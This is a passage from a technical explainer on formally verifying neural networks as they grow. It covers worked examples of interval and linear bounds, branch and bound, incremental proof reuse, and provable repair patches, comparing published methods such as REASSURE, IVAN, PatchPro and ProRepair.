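A component that meets the condition is still only one contributor to the network's answer. Cascade-correlation and *Growing Transformers* both retrain the weights leading into the outputs at every stage. If training changes unit A's outgoing weight from 1 to −1, A's activation counts against an answer it used to support. The frozen part does not limit how large such a change can be.

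New components can also add to an old output. Gesmundo and Maile prove that adding units, attention heads or layers to a transformer leaves its outputs unchanged if the new components' outgoing weights are zero. The proof no longer applies once training makes those weights non-zero, so it doesn't limit how much the outputs can then change.

In a system with several columns or models, adding another can change which one acts. In the robot system built by Kushawaha and colleagues, the language model picks from a list of short skill descriptions, one for each column, and every new column adds a description to the list. The language model might therefore pick the new column for a step that an old column used to perform. The robot would then behave differently, even though the old column still computes exactly what it did before.

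A frozen column may also encounter situations that were absent from its training, because each column starts from wherever the previous one left the objects. In tests on a real robot, the system completed a six-step sequence in four of five trials. The steps were always in the same order, so the trials don't show how the columns would perform in a different one.

### A requirement that fails while the frozen unit stays the same

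A network with two inputs, each either 0 or 1, is small enough to check completely. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, describes one that computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The chapter presents the network whole, but building it in two stages makes it an example of growth.

Stage one has a single hidden unit, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), and its output is y = h₁. If an output of 0.5 or more counts as "yes", this network computes OR. Suppose x₁ is an alarm and "yes" stops a machine. The safety requirement is that y is at least 0.5 whenever x₁ = 1. Only two inputs have x₁ = 1, and the network gives 1 on (1, 0) and 2 on (1, 1), so the requirement holds.

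Stage two freezes h₁, adds h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and changes the output to y = h₁ − 2h₂.

| x₁, x₂ | h₁ in both stages | h₂ | Output, stage one (OR) | Output, stage two (XOR) | Requirement after stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | does not apply |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | does not apply |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | holds |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | fails |

On the input (1, 1), h₁ is still 2, but the new unit subtracts 2, so the machine keeps running while the alarm is on. Checking the whole network after stage two would reveal this. Retraining stage two would not help, because XOR requires a "no" on (1, 1), so the developer has to give up either the new task or the requirement.

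A similar statement about the frozen unit is still true: h₁ is at least 0.5 whenever x₁ = 1. If the developer had kept the old output and added a separate one for XOR, the old output would also still meet the original requirement. The machine's safety would then depend on which output controlled it.

The failure also depends on the new unit's outgoing weight, v. The output on (1, 1) is 2 + v, and the output on (1, 0) is still 1 because h₂ is 0 there. The requirement therefore holds if v is at least −1.5 and fails below that. A proven limit on the new unit's contribution could have protected the requirement, but the network would then not have learned XOR.

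### How much a network can add before a proof fails

Larger networks have too many possible inputs to check one by one, but a verifier can instead prove limits on the outputs. Pham and Sun print part of a certificate for a network with three hidden layers of ten units, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones. It covers an image of a 1 and every variation in which no pixel value changes by more than 0.01. For all these images, the output for digit 0 lies between −3.6951 and −3.4523, and the output for digit 1 lies between 2.5819 and 2.7624. The next section explains how verifiers compute such limits.

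The network chooses the digit with the higher output, so it labels all these images as 1. The margin, the smallest lead digit 1 can have, is at least 2.5819 − (−3.4523) = 6.0342. Pham and Sun don't calculate how much a developer could add with this margin, but simple arithmetic on their printed limits gives the answer.

Suppose that a new component changes each of the two outputs by at most δ, in either direction, on every image that the certificate covers. In the worst case it raises the output for 0 by δ and lowers the output for 1 by δ, so

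new margin ≥ 6.0342 − 2δ

If δ is 3, the margin is still at least 0.0342 and the label cannot change. If δ is 3.1, the lower bound on the margin is −0.1658, because the output for 0 could rise to −0.3523 while the output for 1 falls to −0.5181. The label might still stay the same, since perhaps no single image produces both extremes, but the old certificate and the limit on the addition are no longer enough to guarantee it. Someone has to check the grown network itself.

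Later stages share this allowance. If three stages each change the outputs by at most 1, together they use as much of it as one stage that changes them by 3.

Some proofs hold only for much smaller additions. Pham and Sun also report limits for a collision-avoidance network under the head-on requirement. In their version the highest score wins, so "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. Its score is at most 1.7532, and the score for "weak right" is at least 2.0411. These limits differ by only 0.2879, so the certificate allows additions of up to 0.14 to each output, but not 0.15.

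Limits of this kind can also reject harmless additions. In the OR network, the smallest output that the requirement covers is 1, which is 0.5 above the cut-off. Since h₂ is at most 1 on the four possible inputs, a single limit for all of them would allow an outgoing weight no lower than −0.5. The true limit is −1.5, because h₂ outputs 0 where the margin is smallest. A more detailed check would allow more growth, but it has to examine the old and new parts together.

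New outputs need their own limit. Pham and Sun extend the digit network to recognise 2 and 3 by adding ten units to each hidden layer and two new outputs. The new units do not feed the old ones, so if the old weights were frozen, the outputs for 0 and 1 would never change, and digit 1 would keep its full lead over digit 0. But the network now picks the highest of four outputs. The label is safe if the outputs for 2 and 3 both stay below 2.5819 on every image that the certificate covers. The old certificate does not cover these outputs, because they did not exist when the verifier produced it. The new weights start random, so the label could change even before training begins. If other additions might also lower the output for 1 by as much as 3, the two new outputs would have to stay below −0.4181.

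Ordinary training can easily break this limit, because training on images of 2 and 3 alone does nothing to keep the new outputs low on images of 0 and 1. In one of Pham and Sun's comparison runs, a digit network that had learned 0 and 1 was trained on 2 and 3 without any of the old images. Its accuracy fell from 100% on two digits to 48.1% on four, and none of its 25 proven properties still held. A network that had started to label almost everything as 2 or 3 would be expected to give about the same results. But the old weights could also change in that run, so competition from the new outputs may be only part of the cause.

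Some requirements still hold when new outputs are added. The head-on requirement, for example, is only that "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. As long as "weak right" scores higher than "clear of conflict", the requirement holds however many other kinds of advice are added.

A proof about a component's own outputs generally carries over to every later stage if the component's inputs and everything else in its calculation stay fixed. A proof about the whole network carries over only if what later stages add is proven to stay within a limit for every input the requirement covers.

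## How can a stage be checked, and can earlier proofs be reused?

A stage check must establish what the grown network can output for every input a requirement covers. A verifier starts with the allowed range of each input and works through the network layer by layer. The simplest method keeps only a lower and an upper limit on each unit's value, called interval bounds.

### Interval bounds by hand

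The XOR network in the previous section has two hidden units, h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), and its output is y = h₁ − 2h₂. Suppose each input can now take any value from 0 to 1, and the output must stay between −0.5 and 1.5.

1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so h₁ does too.
2. Subtracting 1 leaves a value between −1 and 1. The ReLU turns anything negative into 0, so h₂ lies between 0 and 1.
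3. The lowest conceivable output combines the lowest h₁ with the highest h₂, which gives 0 − 2 × 1 = −2. The highest combines the highest h₁ with the lowest h₂, which gives 2 − 2 × 0 = 2.

The bounds of −2 to 2 are sound because no allowed input can produce an output outside them, but they are too wide to prove the requirement. The network does meet the requirement, because its output rises from 0 to 1 as the sum rises from 0 to 1, then falls back to 0 as the sum rises from 1 to 2.

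The bounds are loose because step 3 combines values that never occur together. h₁ is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and h₂ is 1 only when both are 1. Interval bounds treat each unit as if it could take any value in its range, regardless of the other units' values. In a deep network the ranges usually become looser with each layer, since each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Interval bounds can therefore fail to prove that a safe network is safe.

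### Bounds made of straight lines

Linear relaxation gives tighter bounds by tracking how each unit depends on the inputs. Methods such as DeepPoly and CROWN bound each unit's value from below and above with two linear expressions.

Write s for x₁ + x₂. Since s is never negative here, h₁ is simply s. The other unit is harder, because s − 1 can have either sign and the graph of a ReLU bends at zero. The verifier encloses the bent graph between straight lines. The line above it joins the two ends of the graph, where s = 0 gives h₂ = 0 and s = 2 gives h₂ = 1:

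h₂ ≤ s/2, so y ≥ s − 2(s/2) = 0

This lower bound is exact, whereas interval bounds gave −2. For the line below the graph, the verifier can choose any slope α from 0 to 1:

h₂ ≥ α(s − 1), so y ≤ s − 2α(s − 1)

With α = 0, this becomes y ≤ s, and s can be as high as 2, so the result is no better than the interval bound. With α = ½, it becomes y ≤ 1, which is exact and proves the requirement. An extension called α-CROWN searches for good slopes automatically. In larger networks, many bent units each add some error, so even the best lines usually leave a gap between the bound and the true maximum.

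### Splitting into cases

If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier can split the problem into cases and bound each one separately. This is branch and bound, which Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues describe in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) as the dominant technique for verifiers that give exact answers. In the XOR network, splitting on the sign of s − 1 removes the bend:

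- If s is at most 1, then h₂ = 0 and y = s, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If s is at least 1, then h₂ = s − 1 and y = 2 − s, which also lies between 0 and 1.

In a larger network, the verifier splits on one unit, bounds both cases, and splits again wherever the bounds are still too loose. It stops when it has proved every case or found an input that breaks the requirement. Once it has split on every unit whose sum can have either sign, the bounds are exact, so with enough time it always reaches an answer.

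Splitting can take a long time, because n such units can produce 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for the 300 units of a collision-avoidance network. Verifiers usually have to check far fewer, because many units keep the same sign over the whole input range and a good rule for choosing the next unit avoids many splits. A verifier can instead split an input's range in half, which works well for the five inputs of the collision-avoidance networks but not for images with thousands of pixels.

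No known method avoids this growth in the worst case. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), a report on the annual contest for verifiers, describes test networks built from 3-SAT, a classic logic problem. The problem is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause in a list holds. Each clause offers three alternatives, such as "a or b or not c". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single unit that computes max(0, c − a − b) can detect when this clause fails. Its output is 1 when a and b are false and c is true, and 0 in the other seven cases.

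A network built from such units, with further units that rule out fractional inputs, violates its requirement exactly when the formula has a solution. A verifier fast on every network would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly. All known algorithms for 3-SAT take exponential time on the hardest cases, and computer scientists call problems at least as hard as 3-SAT NP-hard.

### What verifiers can handle

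The most recent contest took place in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists test networks that range from about 100 weights and biases to 138 million.

| Test set | Weights and biases | Inputs | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a small region gets the same label |
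| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | The advice meets conditions such as the head-on requirement |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | The label survives tiny changes to every pixel |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | The label survives small changes to the pixels |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | A generated obstacle appears at about the requested distance |
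| VGGNet-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them |

The contest set these networks as problems, but a network's presence on the list doesn't mean that any verifier solved it. Size alone is also a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The image generators are large but have only five inputs, and most requirements for image classifiers cover small changes to one picture. The team that proposed the vision transformers reduced them to two or three layers to make verification feasible.

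Other requirements in the contest concern a controller's stability, a power grid's physical limits, or monotonicity, meaning that a larger input must give a larger output. A new format for writing requirements lets one requirement refer to several networks. A developer could use it to require that a grown network's output never differ from the old network's by more than a set amount, which is the kind of limit the margin condition needs.

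Even the largest network in the table has only about a fiftieth as many weights as LLaMA2-7B, the model that *LLaMA Pro* expanded. For the sentence classifiers, a separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The proof covers only the small classifier that reads those numbers, leaving sampled tests to check the language model.

Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN won the main track of the 2025 contest, proving 1,493 requirements and finding counterexamples to another 1,082. The tool combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on graphics processors, and they note that the best tools seem to be converging on this design. The totals include both small and large networks, so they don't show how large a network a verifier can reliably handle.

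A growth loop would also depend on the verifier being correct. Under the stricter of two scoring rules in 2025, three of the seven tools gave wrong answers or failed to supply a valid counterexample, 62 times in all. SobolBox accounted for 55 of these, and its developer states that its claims of safety are not sound. Kaulen and colleagues also found inputs that, because of rounding, broke a requirement on one computer but not on another, so a proof is less trustworthy when its margin is no larger than the rounding error.

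In 2026, α,β-CROWN won the verifier contest again. The runner-up was vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. A high score doesn't prove that a verifier has no errors. One safeguard is to have the verifier store its proof as a certificate that a simpler program can recheck, which Kaulen and colleagues name as a longer-term goal for the contest. Developers also need a stored proof to reuse earlier work when the network changes.

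### Proofs stored layer by layer

Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, store a proof as a chain of sets, S₁ to Sₙ, one for each of a network's n layers. With interval bounds, each set is a list of ranges, one for every unit in the layer. The proof consists of three kinds of statement:

- every allowed input gives first-layer activations that lie in S₁;
- any activations in Sᵢ give next-layer activations that lie in Sᵢ₊₁;
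- every output in Sₙ is safe.

Together, these statements prove the requirement. Each statement about activations covers a single layer, so if training changes one layer, only that layer's statement needs rechecking.

Suppose the XOR network has to meet a looser requirement, keeping its output between −3 and 3. The intervals computed earlier then form a certificate: h₁ lies between 0 and 2, h₂ between 0 and 1, and y between −2 and 2. If training changes h₂'s bias from −1 to −1.1, h₂ lies between 0 and 0.9. This is within the stored range, so the rest of the proof still holds and the output range doesn't have to be recomputed.

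If the bias changes to −0.9 instead, h₂ can reach 1.1, which is outside its stored range. The developer then has to widen that range and continue to the next layer, where y can now go down to −2.2. That is still safe, so the repaired proof holds. In a deeper network, the developer can stop as soon as the new ranges fit inside the stored ranges of some later layer. In the worst case they never fit, and the developer has to verify the whole network again.

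Cheng and Yan consider networks whose weights change but whose layout stays the same. Their chain also suggests how to handle growth. A unit added beside old ones needs its own range, and the developer has to recheck every layer that receives the new unit's activation. The old units' ranges still hold if nothing new feeds into those units.

To reuse the old proof for all the layers after a block inserted between layers i and i + 1, we only need to prove that the block's outputs stay in Sᵢ whenever its inputs do. If Sᵢ is the range 0 to 1, a component that halves its input meets this condition, but the doubling component in the first section doesn't, because its outputs range from 0 to 2.

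Loose bounds can make a certificate easier to reuse, because a unit's values can change and still stay within them. In an example from Cheng and Yan, two inputs range from −1 to 1, and the stored upper limit for a unit in the second layer is 12. When the inputs are allowed to reach 1.1, interval bounds give a new limit of 12.4, which is above the stored one. But an exact calculation over just the first two layers shows that the unit never exceeds 6.2, so the stored proof for the later layers still holds. The same approach could help when a new component sits below frozen layers and widens the range of signals they receive.

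Another option uses a Lipschitz constant, a number that limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Suppose the constant is 100 and every newly allowed input lies within 0.02 of an old one. The outputs can then move at most 100 × 0.02 = 2 beyond their old range. If the old proof showed that the outputs lie between 1 and 8, they now lie between −1 and 10, which still meets a requirement that they stay between −10 and 10.

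### A test on a camera-guided model car

Cheng and Yan tried the method on a one-tenth-scale car that follows a track. Its network takes a 224 × 224-pixel camera image and outputs a number that determines the next point to steer towards. They verified only the layers after the convolutional ones, mainly because verification tools were limited at the time.

The proof starts from the activations that leave the convolutional layers. Cheng and Yan recorded the lowest and highest value of each activation over their data set and added a buffer. While the car was driving, a monitor flagged images that produced values outside these ranges, and each such image led to a wider range for the next proof. The guarantee doesn't cover images whose activations fall outside the verified ranges.

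They then produced four more versions of the network by fine-tuning the upper layers while keeping the convolutional layers frozen, so the same ranges of input activations applied to every version. The table gives the time for each recheck as a percentage of the original verification time.

| What changed | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wider input range, same network | 5.27% | 0.72% | 0.16% | 1.34% |
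| Fine-tuned network | 37.52% | 4.19% | 4.68% | 8.52% |

Cheng and Yan write that incremental verification can "always take less than ten percent" of the original verification time. This is true of seven of the eight values, and they acknowledge the eighth, 37.52%, as an exception. The original verification was already fast in that case, so dividing it into smaller problems saved less.

The times for the fine-tuned networks also depend on parallel computing. Cheng and Yan split each network into two parts, checked them independently, and reported the time for the slower part. Checking the parts one after the other on a single computer could take up to twice as long, which would raise the relative time to as much as 17.04% for case 4 and 75.04% for case 1. The experiment shows that reuse can save a lot of time, but it covers only one small system and doesn't test a network that grew.

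### Reusing the case splits

Ugare and colleagues' tool, IVAN, reuses a different part of an earlier proof, the tree of cases from branch and bound. The root is the whole problem, each split adds two branches, and the leaves at the ends of the branches are the cases the verifier proved. When the weights change, IVAN starts with the old leaves and bounds each one again for the new network.

Reusing the splits from an old proof is sound even if that proof no longer holds. Each split divides the inputs by whether a unit's sum is negative, so the leaves together cover every input whatever the weights are. If the verifier proves the requirement on every leaf for the new network, the requirement holds for all inputs. If it can't prove the requirement on a leaf, it splits that leaf further.

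In a small example with four ReLU units, the first verification needed nine bound calculations, one for each case in the tree, including those the verifier had to split. After the weights changed, starting from scratch would have taken nine again, but reusing the old tree would have taken five, one for each leaf. IVAN also removes splits that did little to tighten the bounds the first time. This left three leaves, so the new proof took three calculations. If IVAN needs more splits, it uses the results of the old ones to make better choices.

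Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on image classifiers whose weights they had rounded to 16 or 8 bits, a common way to make a network smaller and faster. They compared total times on each network for all the requirements that the ordinary verifier could settle. IVAN was 1.87 to 4.43 times as fast as the ordinary verifier with 16-bit weights, and 1.25 to 2.02 times as fast with 8-bit weights. On the collision-avoidance networks, it was 9.5 times as fast with 16-bit weights and 3.1 times as fast with 8-bit weights. The largest gain on a single requirement was from 75.54 seconds to 1.73. On easy requirements, IVAN was often slightly slower, because storing and processing the tree takes time.

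The benefit disappears when the weights change a lot. In another test, the researchers changed every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. At 2%, IVAN was 1.29 to 1.97 times as fast as starting from scratch on all five networks. At 10%, it was slower on four of them. Reusing the old tree might therefore save no time if a growth stage retrained the old weights substantially.

Ugare and colleagues also prove a result for the case where only the last layer's weights change. The old tree is then sure to be enough if the size of the change (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most

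δ = m / (c × a)

where m is the smallest margin in the old proof, c measures how strongly the requirement depends on the outputs, and a is the greatest possible length of the list of activations entering the last layer. With m = 2, c = 1 and a = 10, for example, the change can be as large as 0.2. A later section considers proofs that cover a whole range of weights from the start.

IVAN assumes that the old and new networks have the same architecture, because its tree refers to a fixed set of units. It would have to be extended to handle a network that grows. As long as the old units still exist, splits on their signs still cover every input, so a verifier could start with the old leaves and split on new units where necessary. This would be sound, but IVAN's speed-ups don't show how well it would work. If a stage adds ten units whose signs can vary, each old leaf could split into as many as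 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases.

### Matching assumptions to guarantees

Layer-by-layer certificates are a form of compositional verification, in which a developer proves something about each part and then combines the results. In a common version, assume-guarantee reasoning, the developer specifies what each part assumes about its inputs and guarantees about its outputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda, describes checking the parts separately and then checking that each part's guarantee satisfies the assumptions of the parts that depend on it.

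In a growing network, a developer might prove that a frozen component's activations stay within a certain range. The proof for a new component would assume that range and guarantee a limit on the new component's contribution to the output. A developer could later replace the new component with any other that met the same limit, without redoing the proof for the frozen one. Kaulen and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Duong and colleagues that applies assume-guarantee reasoning to neural networks.

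The same approach can connect a network to the physical system around it. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) derives a requirement for the network from a safety property of the whole system. A specialised verifier then proves that the network meets the requirement, and a theorem prover (a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs) handles the rest of the system. Katz and colleagues did not prove this kind of link for the collision-avoidance networks. If the network still meets its requirement after it grows, the proof about the surrounding system can be reused unchanged.

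### What a frozen lower part saves

If a frozen lower part meets the condition in the previous section and the allowed inputs stay the same, every bound on its units remains valid. A verifier can load those bounds and start where the frozen part ends, which can save a lot of computation when most of the network is frozen.

But starting from stored ranges alone can make the new bounds too loose. In the XOR network, the frozen unit h₁ has a stored range of 0 to 2. A verifier given only this range must allow for both h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 1 at once, which again gives the false lower limit of −2. If the certificate also records that h₁ = x₁ + x₂, the verifier can derive the exact limit of 0. Linear bounds are therefore worth storing as well as ranges, though the verifier will sometimes have to reanalyse the frozen part in detail.

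Everything that changed, and everything that depends on it, still needs checking. In the earlier alarm example, stored bounds on h₁ would have made the new check quicker but could not have replaced it.

Frozen units also still add to the number of possible cases. If a frozen part has ten units whose signs can vary and a new component adds five more, the worst case rises from 2¹⁰ = 1,024 cases to 2¹⁵ = 32,768. After ten such components, it would be 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸. Reusing proofs can keep the actual number far lower, but checks can become harder with every stage even if the new components don't get larger.

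## Can a new part be added with proof that it changes nothing elsewhere?

A grown network would need far less checking if the new component provably contributed 0 on almost every input. Old proofs would still hold on those inputs, because adding 0 uses up none of the margin. Researchers have built components like this for neural network repair, which aims to correct a trained network that gives wrong outputs on some inputs. One approach leaves every existing weight unchanged and adds the output of a small extra network, called a patch, to the original output.

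*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) introduces REASSURE, a method of this kind. It works on ReLU networks because their outputs follow a simple formula within each small part of the input space.

### Linear regions and patches

A ReLU unit is on when its sum is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the rest of the calculation is just multiplying by fixed weights and adding, so each output is an affine function of the inputs, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. All the inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off units form a linear region. Each hidden unit adds one inequality to the region's description, because its sum must stay on the same side of zero.

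The two-unit network in the first section, which computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x, has two linear regions. One unit is on when x is positive, and the other when x is negative.

REASSURE builds a patch in four steps.

1. Take an input that breaks the requirement and work out the inequalities aᵢx ≤ bᵢ that describe its linear region.
2. Find an affine correction p(x) that makes f(x) + p(x) meet the requirement everywhere in the region. Among the corrections that do this, choose one whose largest value in the region, ignoring its sign, is as small as possible.
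3. Build a support network s(x) that outputs 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside it.
4. Use s(x) to switch the correction on and off.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRUNE*, reuse this construction for another purpose and write out the formulas. For a region with N inequalities, the support network is

s(x) = ReLU( Σᵢ g(bᵢ − aᵢx) − N + 1 ), where g(z) = ReLU(γz + 1) − ReLU(γz)

The function g is 1 if an inequality holds, 0 if x violates it by 1/γ or more, and falls linearly in between. If all N inequalities hold, the sum is N and s(x) = 1. If x violates any of them by 1/γ or more, the sum is at most N − 1 and s(x) = 0. A larger γ therefore makes the patch fade faster outside the region.

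The patch itself is

h(x) = ReLU( p(x) + K s(x) − K ) − ReLU( −p(x) + K s(x) − K )

where K is at least as large as p(x) can get, in either direction, on any input the network might receive. When s(x) is 1, the two K terms cancel and h(x) = p(x). When s(x) is 0, neither ReLU receives anything positive, so h(x) = 0. In between, the formula moves p(x) towards zero by K(1 − s(x)), and stops at zero.

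### A patch on a line

Suppose the two-unit network can receive any x from −2 to 2, and its output must not exceed 0.8 when x is between 0 and 1. Since f(x) = x, the network violates this requirement when x is above 0.8 and at most 1. The region to repair runs from 0, where the linear region begins, to 1, where the requirement stops applying.

The correction p(x) = −0.2x lowers the output there to 0.8x, which never exceeds 0.8. Its largest change in the region is 0.2, and no correction can have a smaller maximum, because the output at x = 1 has to fall from 1 to 0.8. Between −2 and 2, p(x) stays between −0.4 and 0.4, so K = 0.4 is enough. With γ = 10, the patch has to fade out within 0.1 of the region.

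| x | s(x) | p(x) | Patch output h(x) | Old output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 1.02 | 0.8 | −0.204 | −0.124 | 1.02 | 0.896 |
| 1.05 | 0.5 | −0.21 | −0.01 | 1.05 | 1.04 |
| 1.1 | 0 | −0.22 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The patch leaves outputs far from the region exactly as they were. Inside the region, it also changes outputs that were fine, such as the one at 0.5. Any other requirement that covers inputs inside the region needs a new check.

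The patch is partly on in a strip just outside the region. Suppose a second requirement is that the output must be at least 1 for x between 1.01 and 2. The original network meets it, but with γ = 10 the patched network outputs only 0.848 at x = 1.01. Raising γ to 1,000 solves this, because the patch then has no effect beyond about x = 1.0005. If the second requirement started at exactly x = 1, no value of γ would help, because the patched network outputs 0.8 there.

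A large γ also has a drawback, because it makes the output rise steeply in the strip. The slope is 4.8 when γ is 10 and about 401 when γ is 1,000, so a tiny change in the input can then change the output noticeably. The Lipschitz method in the previous section, which reuses a proof by limiting how fast the output can change, would give very loose limits for such a network.

To guarantee that the patch is off outside the region, K must be at least as large as the largest correction over all possible inputs. Li and colleagues define K as the largest correction inside the region only, which is 0.2 in this example. With that K, the patch would subtract 0.2 at x = 2, although that input is far from the region.

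### What the theorems guarantee

REASSURE proves that the patched network meets the requirement throughout the repaired region, including at faulty inputs that nobody had found (soundness). It also proves that a patch exists for every faulty input (completeness). To show that a patch exists, let c be any output that the requirement allows throughout the region. The correction p(x) = c − f(x) is affine because f is affine there, and it makes the patched network output c on the whole region. This constant output is crude, but it shows that step 2 always has a solution to improve on.

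The theorem on limited side effects states that a repair does not change outputs away from the repaired region if γ is large enough. A corollary states that, in a series of repairs, patching a new region does not make a previously repaired region incorrect.

When two repaired regions touch, adding their patches applies both corrections at the shared boundary, which can push the output outside its required range. Suppose the regions meet at x = 1, where the original output is 1 and the repaired output must lie between 0.7 and 0.8. If each patch subtracts 0.2 there, the output falls to 0.6. One solution is to extend the first correction over both regions and have the second patch add only the difference between the two corrections.

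Of the methods covered so far, this one comes closest to growth with a preserved proof at every step. A verifier finds a faulty input, the developer adds a patch for the linear region containing it, and the original weights and all earlier patches stay frozen. The repaired regions need no rechecking, whereas Cheng and Yan's layer-by-layer certificates and Ugare and colleagues' case splits only reduce the work of rechecking. Since a network has a finite number of linear regions, the process would eventually repair all of them, though that could take an enormous number of patches.

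### How patches add up

A single patch can be larger than the network it corrects. A collision-avoidance network has 300 hidden units, so up to 300 inequalities describe each linear region. The support network needs two ReLU units for each inequality and one more to combine them, and the patch needs another two for each of the five outputs. That makes 611 units, or fewer if some of the inequalities are redundant.

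*Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Chi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares REASSURE with its own method, PatchPro, on networks that read handwritten digits. The comparison started from images that an attacker had altered slightly so that the network misread them. Both methods repaired every case in each run that finished, and neither lowered accuracy on ordinary images. The table gives the time in seconds when no pixel could change by more than 0.05.

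| Altered images | REASSURE, smaller network | PatchPro, smaller network | REASSURE, larger network | PatchPro, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 381 | 14 | 1,808 | 15 |
| 100 | 763 | 25 | 3,674 | 29 |
| 200 | 1,487 | 61 | 7,399 | 51 |
| 500 | 3,812 | 237 | did not finish | 291 |
| 1,000 | did not finish | 757 | did not finish | 1,033 |

REASSURE took about 7.6 seconds per image on the smaller network and about 37 seconds on the larger one, regardless of the number of images. The runs that did not finish exceeded either the 10,000-second limit or the available memory.

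Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Network Defects by Preimage Synthesis*, measured how far the repairs carried over to new images. They repaired a network using 100 digits with one kind of damage, such as fog or blur, and then tested it on other digits damaged in the same way. One network's accuracy on other foggy digits was 23.20% both before and after REASSURE repaired it using 100 foggy digits. Across all 15 kinds of damage, this network's average accuracy rose only from 75.26% to 75.39%, while its accuracy on clean digits stayed at 96.29%.

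Ma and colleagues write that REASSURE "essentially acts as a look-up table", because it builds a patch and a support network for each faulty input. The method guarantees that a patch is off in other linear regions, so a foggy digit in a different region gets no correction.

*PRUNE* tests how side effects build up with many patches. Li and colleagues use patches to make a network forget chosen training examples, which they define as no longer labeling them correctly. To save computation, they group similar examples and try to use one correction for each group, with a separate support network for each example. On two of the four data sets, test accuracy did not change even after 500 removals. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, it fell by 1.04 percentage points after 100 removals and by 3.98 after 500.

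Accuracy also fell on the training data that the network was supposed to keep. On handwritten digits it dropped by 0.80 points after 500 removals, which is close to the removed images' share of the 60,000 training images (0.83%). Li and colleagues may therefore have left the removed images in the count, in which case the patches may have had no side effects there. That can't explain the 5.63-point drop on photographs, where 500 images are only 1% of the training set. One likely reason for that drop is that they draw the regions around the outputs of the convolutional layers. Different photographs can fall into the same region, so a patch that changes the answer for one can change it for the others.

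### Patches with a separate switch

PatchPro is faster partly because its switch is an ordinary program instead of a set of ReLU units. Each patch is a small separate network, in most of the tests a single linear layer. It covers one neighbourhood, which consists of an image and every version of it in which no pixel changes by more than a set amount. The program, which Chi and colleagues call the indicator, compares each input with the stored neighbourhoods. If the input lies in one of them, the system adds that neighbourhood's patch output to the original network's.

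The program trains the patches using a verifier, DeepPoly, whose straight-line bounds give an upper limit on how far any wrong label could score above the right one in the neighbourhood. Training lowers this limit, and once it is below zero for every wrong label, the repair is proven. If training stalls, the program splits the neighbourhood in two along one pixel's range and tries to prove each half separately. A patch can therefore cover many linear regions at once, rather than just one as in REASSURE.

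Chi and colleagues also apply patches to inputs outside all the stored neighbourhoods. Each of these inputs gets every patch made for images with the label that the original network predicts. For example, if the network predicts "7", all the patches for images of a 7 are switched on. This is meant to make the network more robust on new images, but it gives up the guarantee that nothing changes elsewhere. Accuracy was unchanged in their tests, but they measured it on samples, so the result doesn't prove that other inputs are unaffected.

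The selection also relies on the network that needs repair. If an attacker has made the network misread a 7 as a 1, the system picks the patches for 1. Chi and colleagues suggest detecting such images with a separate sampling-based test, which has a small chance of being wrong. Each patch is trained and proven separately, so if two neighbourhoods overlapped, both patches would be active in the overlap and neither proof would cover their sum.

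For large image classifiers, PatchPro adds its patches near the end of the network and trains them on ranges of activations taken from sampled attacks. An attack outside the sample could produce activations beyond those ranges, so this version has no proof. Ma and colleagues left REASSURE out of their tests on larger image classifiers because it does not directly support models of that size.

### Repair by changing the old weights

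Newer work on provable repair has mostly gone back to changing existing weights. ProRepair, by Ma and colleagues, adjusts a network's early layers and keeps the later ones fixed. It finds a small box of activations that the later layers provably turn into allowed outputs, then trains the early layers until the faulty input's activations fall inside that box. To repair a whole range of inputs, it finds the input that seems to break the requirement most, repairs that input, runs a verifier, and splits the range wherever the proof fails.

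On the digit network described above, ProRepair raised accuracy on new foggy digits from 23.20% to 81.93%. Averaged over all kinds of damage, it reached 88.08% accuracy in 1.6 seconds per repair, compared with 75.39% and 1,921 seconds for REASSURE. Accuracy on clean digits fell slightly, from 96.29% to 95.60%.

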